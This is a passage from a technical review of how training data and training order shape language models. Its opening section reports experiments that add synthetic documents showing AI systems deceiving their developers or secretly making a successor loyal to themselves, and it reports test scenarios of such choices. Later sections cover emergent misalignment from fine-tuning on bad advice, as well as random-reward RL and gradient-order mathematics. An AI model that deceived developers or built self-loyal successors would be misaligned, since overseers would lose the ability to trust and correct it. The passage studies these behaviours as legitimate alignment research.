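The factorial experiments above measured capabilities rather than safety, and most varied choices within a single stage. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on different data, gave them identical post-training, and measured misaligned behaviour before and after post-training. They wanted to know whether models learn expectations about AI behaviour from the fiction, news and research about AI in their training text, and whether post-training removes them.

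### Text about AI systems

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained the baseline model on this text unfiltered. For a second model, they used a keyword list to remove about 9% of documents, including most of those that mention AI. They trained two more models on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of all tokens. One model's synthetic documents show AI systems in high-stakes situations choosing a misaligned action, such as deceiving their developers, while the other's show them choosing an aligned one.

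The researchers also tried adding the synthetic documents late, either in midtraining only or in an extra billion tokens of training afterwards. Every model then received the same SFT and DPO.

The main test has 2,671 scenarios with two possible actions each. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, and the effects are percentage-point differences from the baseline.

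| Change to the training text | Before post-training | After post-training | Effect before | Effect after | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 44.7% | 41.0% | | | |
| AI text filtered out | 30.9% | 31.4% | −13.8 | −9.6 | +4.2 |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | +6.1 | −14.2 | −20.3 |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% | +22.5 | +5.8 | −16.7 |
| Misaligned AI, after midtraining | 73.5% | 47.5% | +28.8 | +6.5 | −22.3 |
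| Aligned AI, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | −35.5 | −28.6 | +6.9 |
| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% | −38.7 | −20.8 | +17.9 |
| Aligned AI, after midtraining | 0.9% | 14.4% | −43.8 | −26.6 | +17.2 |

The rates after post-training are for the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", the closest to the wording used for the base models. The wordings still differ, but anything that shifts all the models equally cancels out of the interaction.

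Most of the benefit of the aligned documents survived post-training, but the effect of the misaligned documents reversed. When included throughout training, they raised the rate by 6.1 points before post-training but left it 14.2 points below the baseline afterwards. A developer who tested only the base models would therefore reject these documents, even though the finished models scored better with them than with unfiltered or filtered text. The final rate was below the baseline under all four system prompts tested, by 8.0 to 15.7 points.

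Misaligned documents added late still raised the final rate by about 6 points. But the interaction is similar in all three cases. Post-training lowered the rates of these models by 20 to 26 points, compared with 4 points for the baseline. The final effects differ in sign mainly because, before post-training, the documents had raised the rate by only 6 points in one case and by 22 to 29 points in the other two.

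Some of this is a general narrowing of the differences between models, since post-training also raised the lowest rates. A straight line fitted to the other seven models in the table predicts a final rate of 39% for a model that starts at 50.8%. The model with misaligned documents throughout ended at 27%, so narrowing alone doesn't explain its result.

Much of the unexplained gap opened before post-training. This model had the same midtraining data as the one trained on misaligned documents only in midtraining, but it also had 5 billion tokens of misaligned documents in pretraining. Its rate was 16.4 points lower than the other model's before post-training and 20.0 points lower after it. Tice and colleagues saw its rate drop sharply during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents hadn't changed, and they have no clear explanation for the drop.

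Tice and colleagues trained each model once, which limits how reliable the reversal is. Their error bars, mostly 1 to 3 points, cover eight ways of wording and ordering the questions, not differences between training runs. The late variants branch from the baseline's own pretraining run, so chance variation in that run largely cancels out when they are compared with the baseline. The models with documents throughout needed new pretraining runs, so the reversal is a comparison between two single runs.

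The evidence for the increase before post-training is also weaker than the evidence for the reduction after it. A rate of 50.8% is close to the 50% expected from random choice, so it doesn't show a preference for misaligned actions. On another 1,503 scenarios with no matching synthetic documents, the increase before post-training was only 0.5 points, while the reduction afterwards was 19.7 points. The results are therefore better evidence that post-training greatly changes the effect of the pretraining data than that it reverses the effect.

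The late variants don't isolate the effect of timing either, because they were trained on about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents, a tenth as many as the models trained on such documents throughout.

Tice and colleagues also combined filtering with aligned documents, completing a two-by-two experiment within pretraining. Before post-training, filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 13.8 percentage points without the aligned documents and by 5.0 points with them (from 9.2% to 4.2%), so the two seem partly redundant. On the odds scale, the interaction has the opposite sign, because filtering multiplied the odds of a misaligned choice by 0.55 without the documents and by 0.43 with them. After post-training, filtering was less effective with the aligned documents than without them on both scales. With them, it lowered the rate by only 1.8 points, so a developer who already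 has such documents would gain little from filtering.

The size of all these effects probably depends on the post-training recipe. Its safety examples dealt mostly with toxic or dangerous requests from users, whereas the scenarios test deception and power-seeking. This mismatch may be why post-training lowered the baseline's rate by only 4 points. Post-training aimed at preventing deception might leave a smaller difference between the models.

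### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to remove

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, had already found a similar reversal with toxic language. Tice and colleagues suggest that the two reversals may have the same cause. Li and colleagues pretrained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. They trained two models on each mix, using different random seeds.

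They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. Besides SFT and DPO, they tried a prompt that asks for respectful answers, and steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a "toxic" direction while it writes. An automated rater scored the answers from 0 to 100, where higher is more toxic:

| Treatment | Clean pretraining | 10% toxic pretraining | Effect of toxic data | Interaction with treatment |
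|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | +8.1 | |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | −3.0 | −11.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | −1.7 | −9.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | −11.4 | −19.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | −20.0 | −28.1 |

The toxic data made the untreated model worse and every treated model better. These are crossover interactions, so no change of scale could remove them. The effects had the same signs on a second set of prompts. The benefit under SFT is too small for two seeds to really establish, but the benefit under DPO is much larger and came with little decline in general ability. After DPO, the loss on ordinary web text was 2.73 with the toxic data and 2.71 without it.

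Li and colleagues explain the result by how a model represents toxicity. A network has to represent more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

where each v is a direction of length 1. If a developer pushes the model's activity a distance s along the toxicity direction, its activity along another concept's direction changes by s times the overlap. A concept with low entanglement is therefore easier to suppress without side effects.

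The researchers tested the idea in tiny networks that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. Even if the features' directions are spread as evenly as possible, their average entanglement can't be lower than √(8/44), or about 0.43. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and the difference shrank as the researchers added examples. In the larger models, simple classifiers that detect toxicity from the models' internal activity were about one percentage point more accurate, on average, when pretraining included 25% toxic data.

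This supports the first half of the explanation, that toxic data gives the model a clearer concept of toxicity. Nobody has shown that the clearer concept causes the better results after DPO. The models' ability to detect toxicity kept improving as the share of toxic data grew, but toxicity after DPO was lowest at 15% (26.9) and rose to 29.3 at 20%. The explanation is consistent with this if more toxic data also strengthens the tendency that the later treatment has to remove, which would work against the benefit of a clearer concept.

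This explanation fits the results of Tice and colleagues less well, because most of the unexpected drop in their experiment came before post-training, when nobody was trying to remove anything. It could still apply to the 20 to 26 points that post-training removed from each model whose training data included misaligned documents. Tice and colleagues released their models, so other researchers could measure how entangled the relevant concepts are in each one.

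### When earlier training makes little difference

Emergent misalignment seems to be much less sensitive to earlier training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. All four became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on each dataset, and no pretraining mix consistently protected against this. The aligned documents changed the model's starting behaviour but not its response to this kind of fine-tuning.

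In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar result for earlier safety training. They took GPT-4o and a "helpful-only" version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned both on incorrect advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. Both became misaligned to a similar degree over three seeds per dataset, so the interaction between safety training and bad advice was close to zero.

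This held only for SFT. When Wang and colleagues used RL to reward incorrect answers in another model, o3-mini, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest that the starting model matters more in RL because it generates its own training data. If a model rarely generates harmful answers, RL has fewer of them to reinforce.

If this is right, it is a three-way interaction, in which the training method determines whether safety training changes the effect of bad data. But the comparison also involves different models, GPT-4o and then o3-mini, so the method may not explain the difference. The researchers also stopped each RL run at the last checkpoint that was coherent enough, so the models could have had different amounts of training.

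Earlier training may still influence which questions a misaligned model answers badly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) scored the harmlessness of pretrained models and of the misaligned models trained from them on the same questions. On the two larger question sets, the average correlation was 0.30, so the pretrained models' scores account for about 9% of the variation between questions in the misaligned models' scores. Some questions may elicit harmful answers from any model, in which case even this correlation has little to do with the particular pretraining data.

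### Reasoning data and the gain that appears after SFT

To improve a model's capabilities, developers can include worked solutions to mathematics, science and coding problems in pretraining, SFT or both. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, a study by Nvidia and several universities, pretrained four models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. One model's pretraining included no reasoning data. For the other three, reasoning data made up 20% of the tokens and came from a small, high-quality dataset, a large, diverse one, or both. The researchers then used the small, high-quality dataset for SFT on all four models.

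| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average score before SFT | Average score after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| High-quality | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Diverse | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Scores are lower after SFT because the researchers switched to harder tests, so scores can only be compared within a column. Adding the high-quality data to the diverse data did not change the average score before SFT but raised it by 4.25 points afterward. Akter and colleagues call this a latent effect that SFT unlocks. A team that chose its pretraining data by testing base models would have seen no reason to include the high-quality set.

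The gain may have been partly visible before SFT. At that stage, adding the high-quality data raised the average on coding tests by 2.7 points and lowered the mathematics average by 3.2, and the harder tests used later might also have shown an advantage. Establishing that SFT created the gain would require running the same tests before and after it. Repeated data is also a simpler explanation than latent potential. The high-quality dataset was also the SFT dataset, so the models that had it in pretraining were trained on the same examples again.

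The high-quality data added 7.4 points after SFT when it was the only reasoning data in pretraining, and 4.25 points when the diverse data was also included. That suggests the two datasets are partly redundant. But since reasoning data always filled 20% of the mix, adding one dataset also meant using less of the other.

Akter and colleagues tested whether a model without reasoning data in pretraining could catch up through more SFT. Doubling its SFT data raised its average to 34.0, still 3.3 points below the weakest of the other three models. They report a gain of 7.4 points from doubling, but the starting score of 26.6 in that comparison appears to be an average over several SFT datasets. Measured from the 29.9 in the table, the gain is 4.1 points.

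They conclude that SFT can't replace reasoning data in pretraining, but doubling SFT once isn't enough to show that. About three quarters of the remaining 3.3-point gap comes from coding, and in science the model with doubled SFT was slightly ahead (40.7 to 40.0). The total amounts of reasoning data also differed greatly, since pretraining supplied about 200 billion tokens of it. The result does show that doubling a normal amount of SFT is not enough, which is probably what most developers want to know.

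The benefit of reasoning data in pretraining also depends on the SFT data. The three models pretrained with reasoning data averaged 45.0 after SFT on the high-quality set but 31.5 after SFT on the diverse set. The lower average is barely above the 29.9 scored by the model that had high-quality SFT data but no reasoning data in pretraining.

Akter and colleagues report that the advantage widens at every stage and reaches about 19 points after RL. But their SFT figure, 9.3 points, averages over several models and SFT datasets, while their RL figure compares only the strongest model with the weakest. The gap between those two models was 11.4 points before SFT, 21.0 after SFT and 18.7 after RL, each on a different set of tests. The advantage lasts through RL, but these figures don't show that RL increases it.

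### How pretraining sets the returns to RL

Measuring how the gain from RL changes with pretraining requires training many models at both stages. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, made this practical by using chess, which small models can learn and a program can grade. They pretrained models on records of human games, used SFT to teach them to list possible continuations before moving, and then applied RL on puzzles. A model received a reward of 1 if every move in its solution was correct and 0 otherwise. The RL experiments covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with models from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

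The share of puzzles solved on the first attempt followed a simple formula:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

Here L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the compute spent on RL, and C₀ a fixed reference amount. The first term sets the level of the score, and g is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The slope g rose with the amount of pretraining, and its correlation with the logarithm of T was 0.84. If pretraining and RL didn't interact, g would be the same for every model.

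A one-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern across 14 checkpoints taken between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. In both domains, models pretrained for longer scored higher after a given amount of RL and improved faster during it.

The formula applies only to puzzles of intermediate difficulty. On easy puzzles, the stronger models approached the maximum score and their measured gains from RL shrank, as in the earlier example where two choices looked redundant on an easy test. The result also depends on how success is measured. RL consistently raised the chance of solving a puzzle on the first attempt, but for the larger models it barely changed the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. Spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised that second chance by more than RL did.

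One reason for the interaction is that group relative policy optimization, which Shen and colleagues used, learns nothing from a question whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. If each of 16 answers is correct with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts is correct is 1.6% when p is 0.1%, 15% when p is 1%, and 81% when p is 10%. By raising p, better pretraining can therefore make RL on hard questions many times more informative, even while the model still gets most of them wrong.

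On easy chess puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured.

However, the starting success rate doesn't fully determine how much a model gains from RL. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied RL to checkpoints from OLMo 2's training, using synthetic arithmetic problems. Two checkpoints started at 3.5% accuracy and were trained with the same correct rewards, but one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. Pretraining had evidently changed something that starting accuracy didn't measure.

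### Random rewards

Some models improve even when the rewards contain no information. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect rewards, the 2025 paper *Spurious Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, so whether a bad reward appears to work depends on the base model.

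It is surprising that random rewards do anything consistent. If the advantage A has an average of zero and is independent of the answer y, the expected update is

E[A ∇log p(y)] = E[A] × E[∇log p(y)] = 0

Individual updates still move the model, but on average they have no preferred direction. A systematic gain must come from a part of the algorithm that this equation leaves out, or from how the model responds to accumulated random updates.

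The original paper proposed the first of these. The algorithm clips large changes in probability, and the researchers argued that under random rewards this favours whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which works well on mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the effect, and that the strength of the model matters instead. An accurate model writes few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce, so the training does less damage.

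*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes Qwen's gains from random rewards to contamination, the presence of test questions in the pretraining data. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that random rewards switch Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Part of the gain may also come from adapting to the test format, since a mismatched prompt template probably made the base model's initial score too low.

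All of these comparisons between Qwen and Llama are limited by the effect modification discussed earlier. The two families differ in so many ways that contamination, coding style or general strength could each explain the results. Mao and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing checkpoints of one model, and they ruled out memorised answers by generating new arithmetic problems.

| OLMo 2 checkpoint | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
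|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens of pretraining | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| 3.9 trillion tokens, the end of pretraining | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into midtraining | | +26.8 |

Contamination therefore can't be the whole explanation. Only 5 billion tokens separate the last two checkpoints, so the jump from 4.3 to 26.8 points probably depends more on the kind of midtraining data than on the amount. But the 26.8 is an average over eight runs, four of which reached 59% to 77.5% while the rest gained far less. Across twelve midtraining checkpoints, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three. It would be hard to predict from these results whether random rewards will help at a given checkpoint.

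Mao and colleagues then tested whether a later checkpoint gains more only because it writes better answers. They collected answers from the last two checkpoints in the table, assigned random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on exactly the same answers and rewards. Each figure is an average of 16 runs:

| Source of the answers | Gain for the pretraining checkpoint | Gain for the midtraining checkpoint |
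|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Midtraining checkpoint | +2.9 | +13.7 |

The midtraining checkpoint gained more from either set of answers, which Mao and colleagues take as evidence that the difference comes from the model being trained. The interaction is clear in percentage points, but the two checkpoints started at 2.5% and 13.5%, and most of the difference disappears when the gains are measured in odds. The average accuracies imply that training on the midtraining checkpoint's answers multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2 for one checkpoint and 2.4 for the other. The best runs are harder to explain by the different starting accuracies. Trained on the pretraining checkpoint's answers, the midtraining checkpoint reached 80% in one run, while the pretraining checkpoint never ended above 9.5%.

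A final experiment suggests that the gains come from drawing out a skill the model already has. Mao and colleagues took a checkpoint from later in midtraining, with an accuracy of 20.5%, and replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens, but kept the surrounding instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs still reached 68.5% on ordinary test problems. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never rose above 23%. The training included no problems or correct answers, so the model must have learned the arithmetic in earlier stages.

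## Why the order of training steps matters mathematically

The pretraining experiments above changed what went into each stage but kept the stages in the same order. Changing the order can also produce a different model, and a short calculation for two small gradient steps shows why.

### One step on each of two losses

Suppose a developer starts from parameters θ₀ and takes one gradient step on a loss L_A and one on a loss L_B. The losses could come from two batches, two datasets or two objectives. Let g_A and g_B be their gradients at θ₀, and let H_A and H_B be their Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives that describe how each gradient changes when the parameters move.

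After the step on A, the parameters are θ₀ − ηg_A. The step on B uses the gradient of L_B at that point, which is

g_B − η H_B g_A + O(η²)

where O(η²) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as η² when the learning rate η falls. Multiplying by η and subtracting gives the endpoint for A then B, and the same argument gives the endpoint for B then A:

θ_AB = θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A + O(η³)

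θ_BA = θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_A g_B + O(η³)

The parts proportional to η are identical, so they cancel:

θ_AB − θ_BA = η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + O(η³)

The expression in parentheses is the Lie bracket, or bracket for short. Its first product is the change a step on A makes to the gradient of B, and its second is the change a step on B makes to the gradient of A. To leading order, the sequence of the steps matters when these two changes differ. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) proves the formula with an explicit bound on the O(η³) error, which is zero if both Hessians are constant.

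Consider a model with one parameter that starts at 0, with L_A = (θ − 1)²/2, L_B = (θ + 1)² and η = 0.1. Loss A pulls the parameter towards 1, and loss B pulls it towards −1. If A comes first, the parameter moves to 0.1, where the gradient of L_B is 2.2, and then to −0.12. If B comes first, it moves to −0.2, where the gradient of L_A is −1.2, and then to −0.08. The formula gives the difference exactly, because both losses are quadratic:

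0.1² × (2 × (−1) − 1 × 2) = −0.04

With η = 0.01, each step would be a tenth as long, and the difference due to order would be −0.0004, a hundredth as large.

Longer training in the same example produces much larger differences. Taking k small steps on one loss is roughly like taking one step k times as long, so the bracket predicts a difference of −0.04 × k²:

| Steps on each loss | A then B | B then A | Difference | Bracket's prediction |
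|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 3 | −0.35 | −0.08 | −0.26 | −0.36 |
| 10 | −0.82 | 0.34 | −1.16 | −4.00 |
| Until convergence | −1 | 1 | −2 | no limit |

At convergence, the parameter reaches the optimum of whichever loss came last, regardless of the earlier stage. In a large network, many parameter settings can fit the same data, so a later stage doesn't necessarily erase the effects of an earlier one. If L_A and L_B depended on separate sets of parameters, the order would make no difference, however long training lasted.

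*Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning* (2023), a theoretical paper by Benoit Dherin, introduced the bracket to the study of neural networks. Dherin argues that the bracket is likely to be near zero when successive batches come from similar data, and large when the data change sharply. If L_A and L_B are the same loss, the two products are equal and the bracket is zero. By this reasoning, swapping two batches within a well-shuffled dataset should matter less than swapping a batch of chat examples with a batch of code.

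### Interaction without order dependence, and the reverse

An interaction compares two steps taken together with the same steps taken separately, whereas order dependence compares two ways of taking them together. Let L_E be a target loss, for example on held-out mathematics problems or on refusals of dangerous requests, with gradient g_E and Hessian H_E at θ₀. Expanding each of the four results in the earlier interaction formula around θ₀ gives, to leading order,

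interaction, A then B = η² (g_Aᵀ H_E g_B + g_Eᵀ H_B g_A)

interaction, B then A = η² (g_Aᵀ H_E g_B + g_Eᵀ H_A g_B)

Each product is a single number. The term g_Aᵀ H_E g_B comes from the curvature of the target loss. It is the same in both orders, and it can be present even when neither step changes the other's gradient. The remaining term arises because whichever step comes first changes the gradient used by the other. Swapping the order changes only this term, so the effect of order on the target loss is

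L_E(θ_AB) − L_E(θ_BA) = η² g_Eᵀ (H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + O(η³)

Three small examples, all with η = 0.1, show that interaction effects and order dependence can occur separately. In the first, a model has two parameters, u and v, which both start at 0. Step A changes only u, raising it to 0.1, and step B changes only v, also raising it to 0.1. The target loss is 1 − uv, so it falls only if both parameters have moved. The second example uses the two losses from the one-parameter model, with θ itself as the target loss. The third replaces L_B with 2θ, whose gradient is 2 everywhere.

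| Example | Start | A only | B only | A then B | B then A | Interaction, A first | Interaction, B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parameters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Original losses | 0 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| L_B = 2θ | 0 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.08 | 0 | +0.02 |

With separate parameters, A and B interact, but their order doesn't matter. With the original losses, reversing the order changes the sign of the interaction. With L_B = 2θ, the effects of A and B add exactly when A comes first, but order still matters. A factorial experiment that always runs the stages in one order could therefore find no interaction and miss an effect of order. Running the reverse order as well would reveal an interaction, because the interactions in the two orders differ by exactly the effect of order.

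Whether two training steps interact can depend on the scale used to measure performance. But an order effect is a direct comparison between two finished models, one trained in each order, so a strictly increasing change of scale cannot alter which order is better.

Measurements on language models fit this distinction. In *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) fine-tuned models briefly on single tasks using LoRA, then added together the parameter changes from two tasks. They compared the resulting shift in internal activity with the sum of the two separate shifts. The mismatch was 14% in Pythia-160M and 32% in Qwen2.5-7B, so the larger model was further from additive. They also measured how far the parameters had to move before the difference between the two training orders reached 10% of the total movement. This distance was about 0.0009 in Pythia-160M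 and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-7B, so the smaller model was far more sensitive to order. Distances are only roughly comparable across model sizes, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Optimizers with memory

The bracket formula assumes plain gradient descent, where a step depends only on the current parameters and the current batch. Momentum, a common addition, replaces the gradient with a running average m of past gradients:

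m ← βm + (1 − β)g

θ ← θ − ηm

Suppose m starts at 0 and the steps are so small that the gradients hardly change. After two steps, the total movement is

−η [ (1 − β²) × first gradient + (1 − β) × second gradient ]

With β = 0.9, a typical value, the weights are 0.19 and 0.10. The earlier gradient counts for more because it contributes to both updates, while the later one contributes only to the last. Swapping the two batches therefore changes the result by

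θ_AB − θ_BA = ηβ(1 − β)(g_B − g_A) + O(η²)

This effect is proportional to η instead of η², and it occurs even without curvature. In the one-parameter example with momentum, the parameter ends at −0.0012 if A comes first and at −0.0278 if B comes first. The difference is +0.027, whereas plain gradient descent gave −0.04, so momentum reverses which order ends higher. Reducing η to 0.01 shrinks the difference only tenfold, to 0.0027.

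A smaller learning rate makes the parameters move less, so the gradients change less and the bracket effect fades. The weights of 0.19 and 0.10 stay the same because momentum carries past gradients forward for a fixed number of steps, whatever the learning rate.

*Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, a second paper by Sweeney (2026), extends the argument to AdamW, which also keeps a running average of the squared gradients. With typical settings, the weight of a gradient falls from 0.815 to 0.100 across a window of 16 steps. Sweeney then fine-tuned Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA at several learning rates and measured how fast the effect of order grew with the learning rate η. An effect proportional to η^p has slope p on a log-log plot. Variance is a squared quantity, so its slope should be 2p.

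| Optimizer | Slope of the order effect | Slope of the variance across orders |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | about 2 | 4.00 |
| Momentum | 0.998 | 2.00 |
| AdamW | about 0.91 | 1.83 |

As a control, Sweeney lengthened the optimizer's memory as the learning rate fell, so that the memory covered a roughly constant distance instead of a constant number of steps. The slope of the order effect returned to about 1.97, which is good evidence that the memory causes the change. The variance slopes come from a single Pythia-1B checkpoint, which Sweeney copied with its full optimizer state and trained on the same 16 batches in different orders.

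These measurements stop at the end of a short window, before the later gradients have had their full effect. For plain momentum, a gradient computed r steps before the end has weight 1 − βʳ. With β = 0.9, that is 0.9948 after 50 steps and 0.9954 after 51, so two neighbouring batches far from the end count almost equally. Most of momentum's direct effect therefore comes in the last few dozen steps. AdamW's average of squared gradients usually has a longer memory and rescales every update, so AdamW's effect may last longer.

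How the effects add up over a full run also depends on how the developer orders the data. Under Sweeney's assumptions, including that later training damps earlier differences, the total effect over N windows grows as η√N if the developer reshuffles each window independently, and as ηN if every window has the same ordering bias. Sorting a dataset by topic could therefore have a much larger effect than any random shuffle. Sweeney also cites an experiment in which sensitivity to order fell sharply when the researchers reset the optimizer's state, so resetting it between two stages should prevent the first stage from affecting the second through that state.

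Even random shuffling can change an experiment's conclusion. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B for 512 AdamW steps on either an equal mix of mathematics and code or a 70/30 mix, with 25 shuffles of each. The table gives the mean loss of the equal mix minus that of the 70/30 mix. It also pairs each run on one mix with each run on the other, and gives the share of these 625 pairs whose difference had the opposite sign from the mean difference. The last column applies the earlier formula for run-to-run noise, treating the measured difference as the true one.

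| Learning rate | Mean difference in loss | Standard deviation across shuffles | Pairings with the opposite sign | Runs needed per mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10⁻⁵ | +0.00159 | 0.00111 | 16.5% | 8 |
| 1×10⁻⁴ | +0.00083 | 0.00168 | 33.0% | 64 |
| 2×10⁻⁴ | −0.00127 | 0.00422 | 43.7% | 173 |

At the highest learning rate, comparing one run of each mix identifies the better mix only slightly more often than chance. The noise rose 3.8-fold while the learning rate rose fourfold, close to the proportional growth that the theory predicts for AdamW. The better mix also appears to change with the learning rate, which would be a crossover interaction. But the standard error of the difference at the highest learning rate is about 0.0012, almost as large as the difference, so 25 runs per mix can't establish the reversal. The differences are also so small that a developer would lose little by picking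 the wrong mix.

### Predicting the better order

Ten datasets can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so it would be valuable to be able to choose an order without trying them all. The formula for the target loss suggests training on A before B if g_Eᵀ(H_B g_A − H_A g_B) is negative at the starting checkpoint. *Commute Your Domains* (2025), by Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya, had already used this quantity to check whether a given data schedule could be improved, but not to construct one.

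Sweeney's *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* uses gradients and Hessian-vector products to predict which order of two datasets is better. A language model's full Hessian is far too large to store, but a computer can calculate its product with a vector directly, using about twice the compute of a gradient. Each prediction therefore takes about as much compute as seven gradients, while training for k steps on each dataset in both orders takes 4k gradients. Sweeney made each prediction once, before training, and then trained in both orders to see which gave the lower loss on held-out target data. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

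| Training | Model | 1 step per dataset | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, plain gradient descent | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.1% | 73.1% | |
| DPO, plain gradient descent | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.9% | 72.2% | |
| Ordinary text, plain gradient descent | Llama-3.2-1B | 93.0% | 81.5% | 65.3% |
| Ordinary text, AdamW | Llama-3.2-1B | | 57.1% | 46.7% |

With plain gradient descent, the predictions were still useful at 50 steps. Following them avoided 54.7% of the extra loss that would come from choosing the order at random, because many of the wrong predictions were for cases where the order hardly mattered. Using curvature also makes the predictions more accurate. After one step on Llama-3.2-1B, the bracket was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 77.5% for a simpler rule that trains last on the dataset whose gradient direction is most similar to the target's.

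With AdamW, the predictions are close to chance. We would expect this from the theory of optimizer memory, since the bracket leaves out AdamW's largest order effect. A version of the score that allowed for AdamW's memory reached 59.6% at ten steps. Most developers train with AdamW or something similar, so the method doesn't yet apply to their pipelines. In the main language model experiments, Sweeney also trained only part of the final layer, about 1–2% of the parameters. When training covered parts of eight layers, accuracy after one step was 80.9%.

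Sweeney suggests using the same method to protect a capability, with a loss that measures the capability as the target. For instance, a developer who wants to preserve refusals could ask whether safety examples should come before or after mathematics. None of these experiments tested that, and a small change in the loss on example refusals may not mean that the model refuses more or less often.

### A forecast that failed on new data

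The bracket depends on gradients and Hessians, which a developer has to estimate from samples of data. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tested how much the sample matters. They summarised each pair of tasks by

κ = |H_B g_A − H_A g_B| / |g_A + g_B|

where the bars denote the length of a vector. To leading order, the distance between the two endpoints is a fraction ηκ of the distance moved. In the one-parameter example κ is 4, so at η = 0.1 the formula predicts 40%, and the true figure is 33%.

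In seven language models with up to 7 billion parameters, the measured fraction closely matched ηκ, with a median ratio of 1.002 between the two when both used the same batches. The learning rate at which the fraction reached 10% ranged from 0.000017 to 0.05, depending on the model and pair of tasks. Within one model, κ varied by a factor of up to 15 between pairs, so no single learning rate is small enough to make order irrelevant for every pair. Training all parameters instead of a LoRA adapter typically made κ about four times larger.

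This agreement confirms the mathematics, but a developer needs predictions for batches the model hasn't trained on yet. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko therefore preregistered a second test on four new models. They estimated the bracket on one sample, took the training steps on another, and measured the effect on a third. They compared the predicted and actual directions of the parameter difference by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The median cosine was 0.9987 when the bracket and the training steps used the same sample, but 0.043 when they used different ones. The predicted effects on task losses were much less accurate than predicting no effect.

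The test's overall result was invalid under its registered rules because the planned learning rate fell outside the permitted range in 73 of the 120 combinations of model, seed and task pair. The poor predictions come from the remaining 47 combinations. They provide no support for a forecast, though they don't prove that one is impossible.

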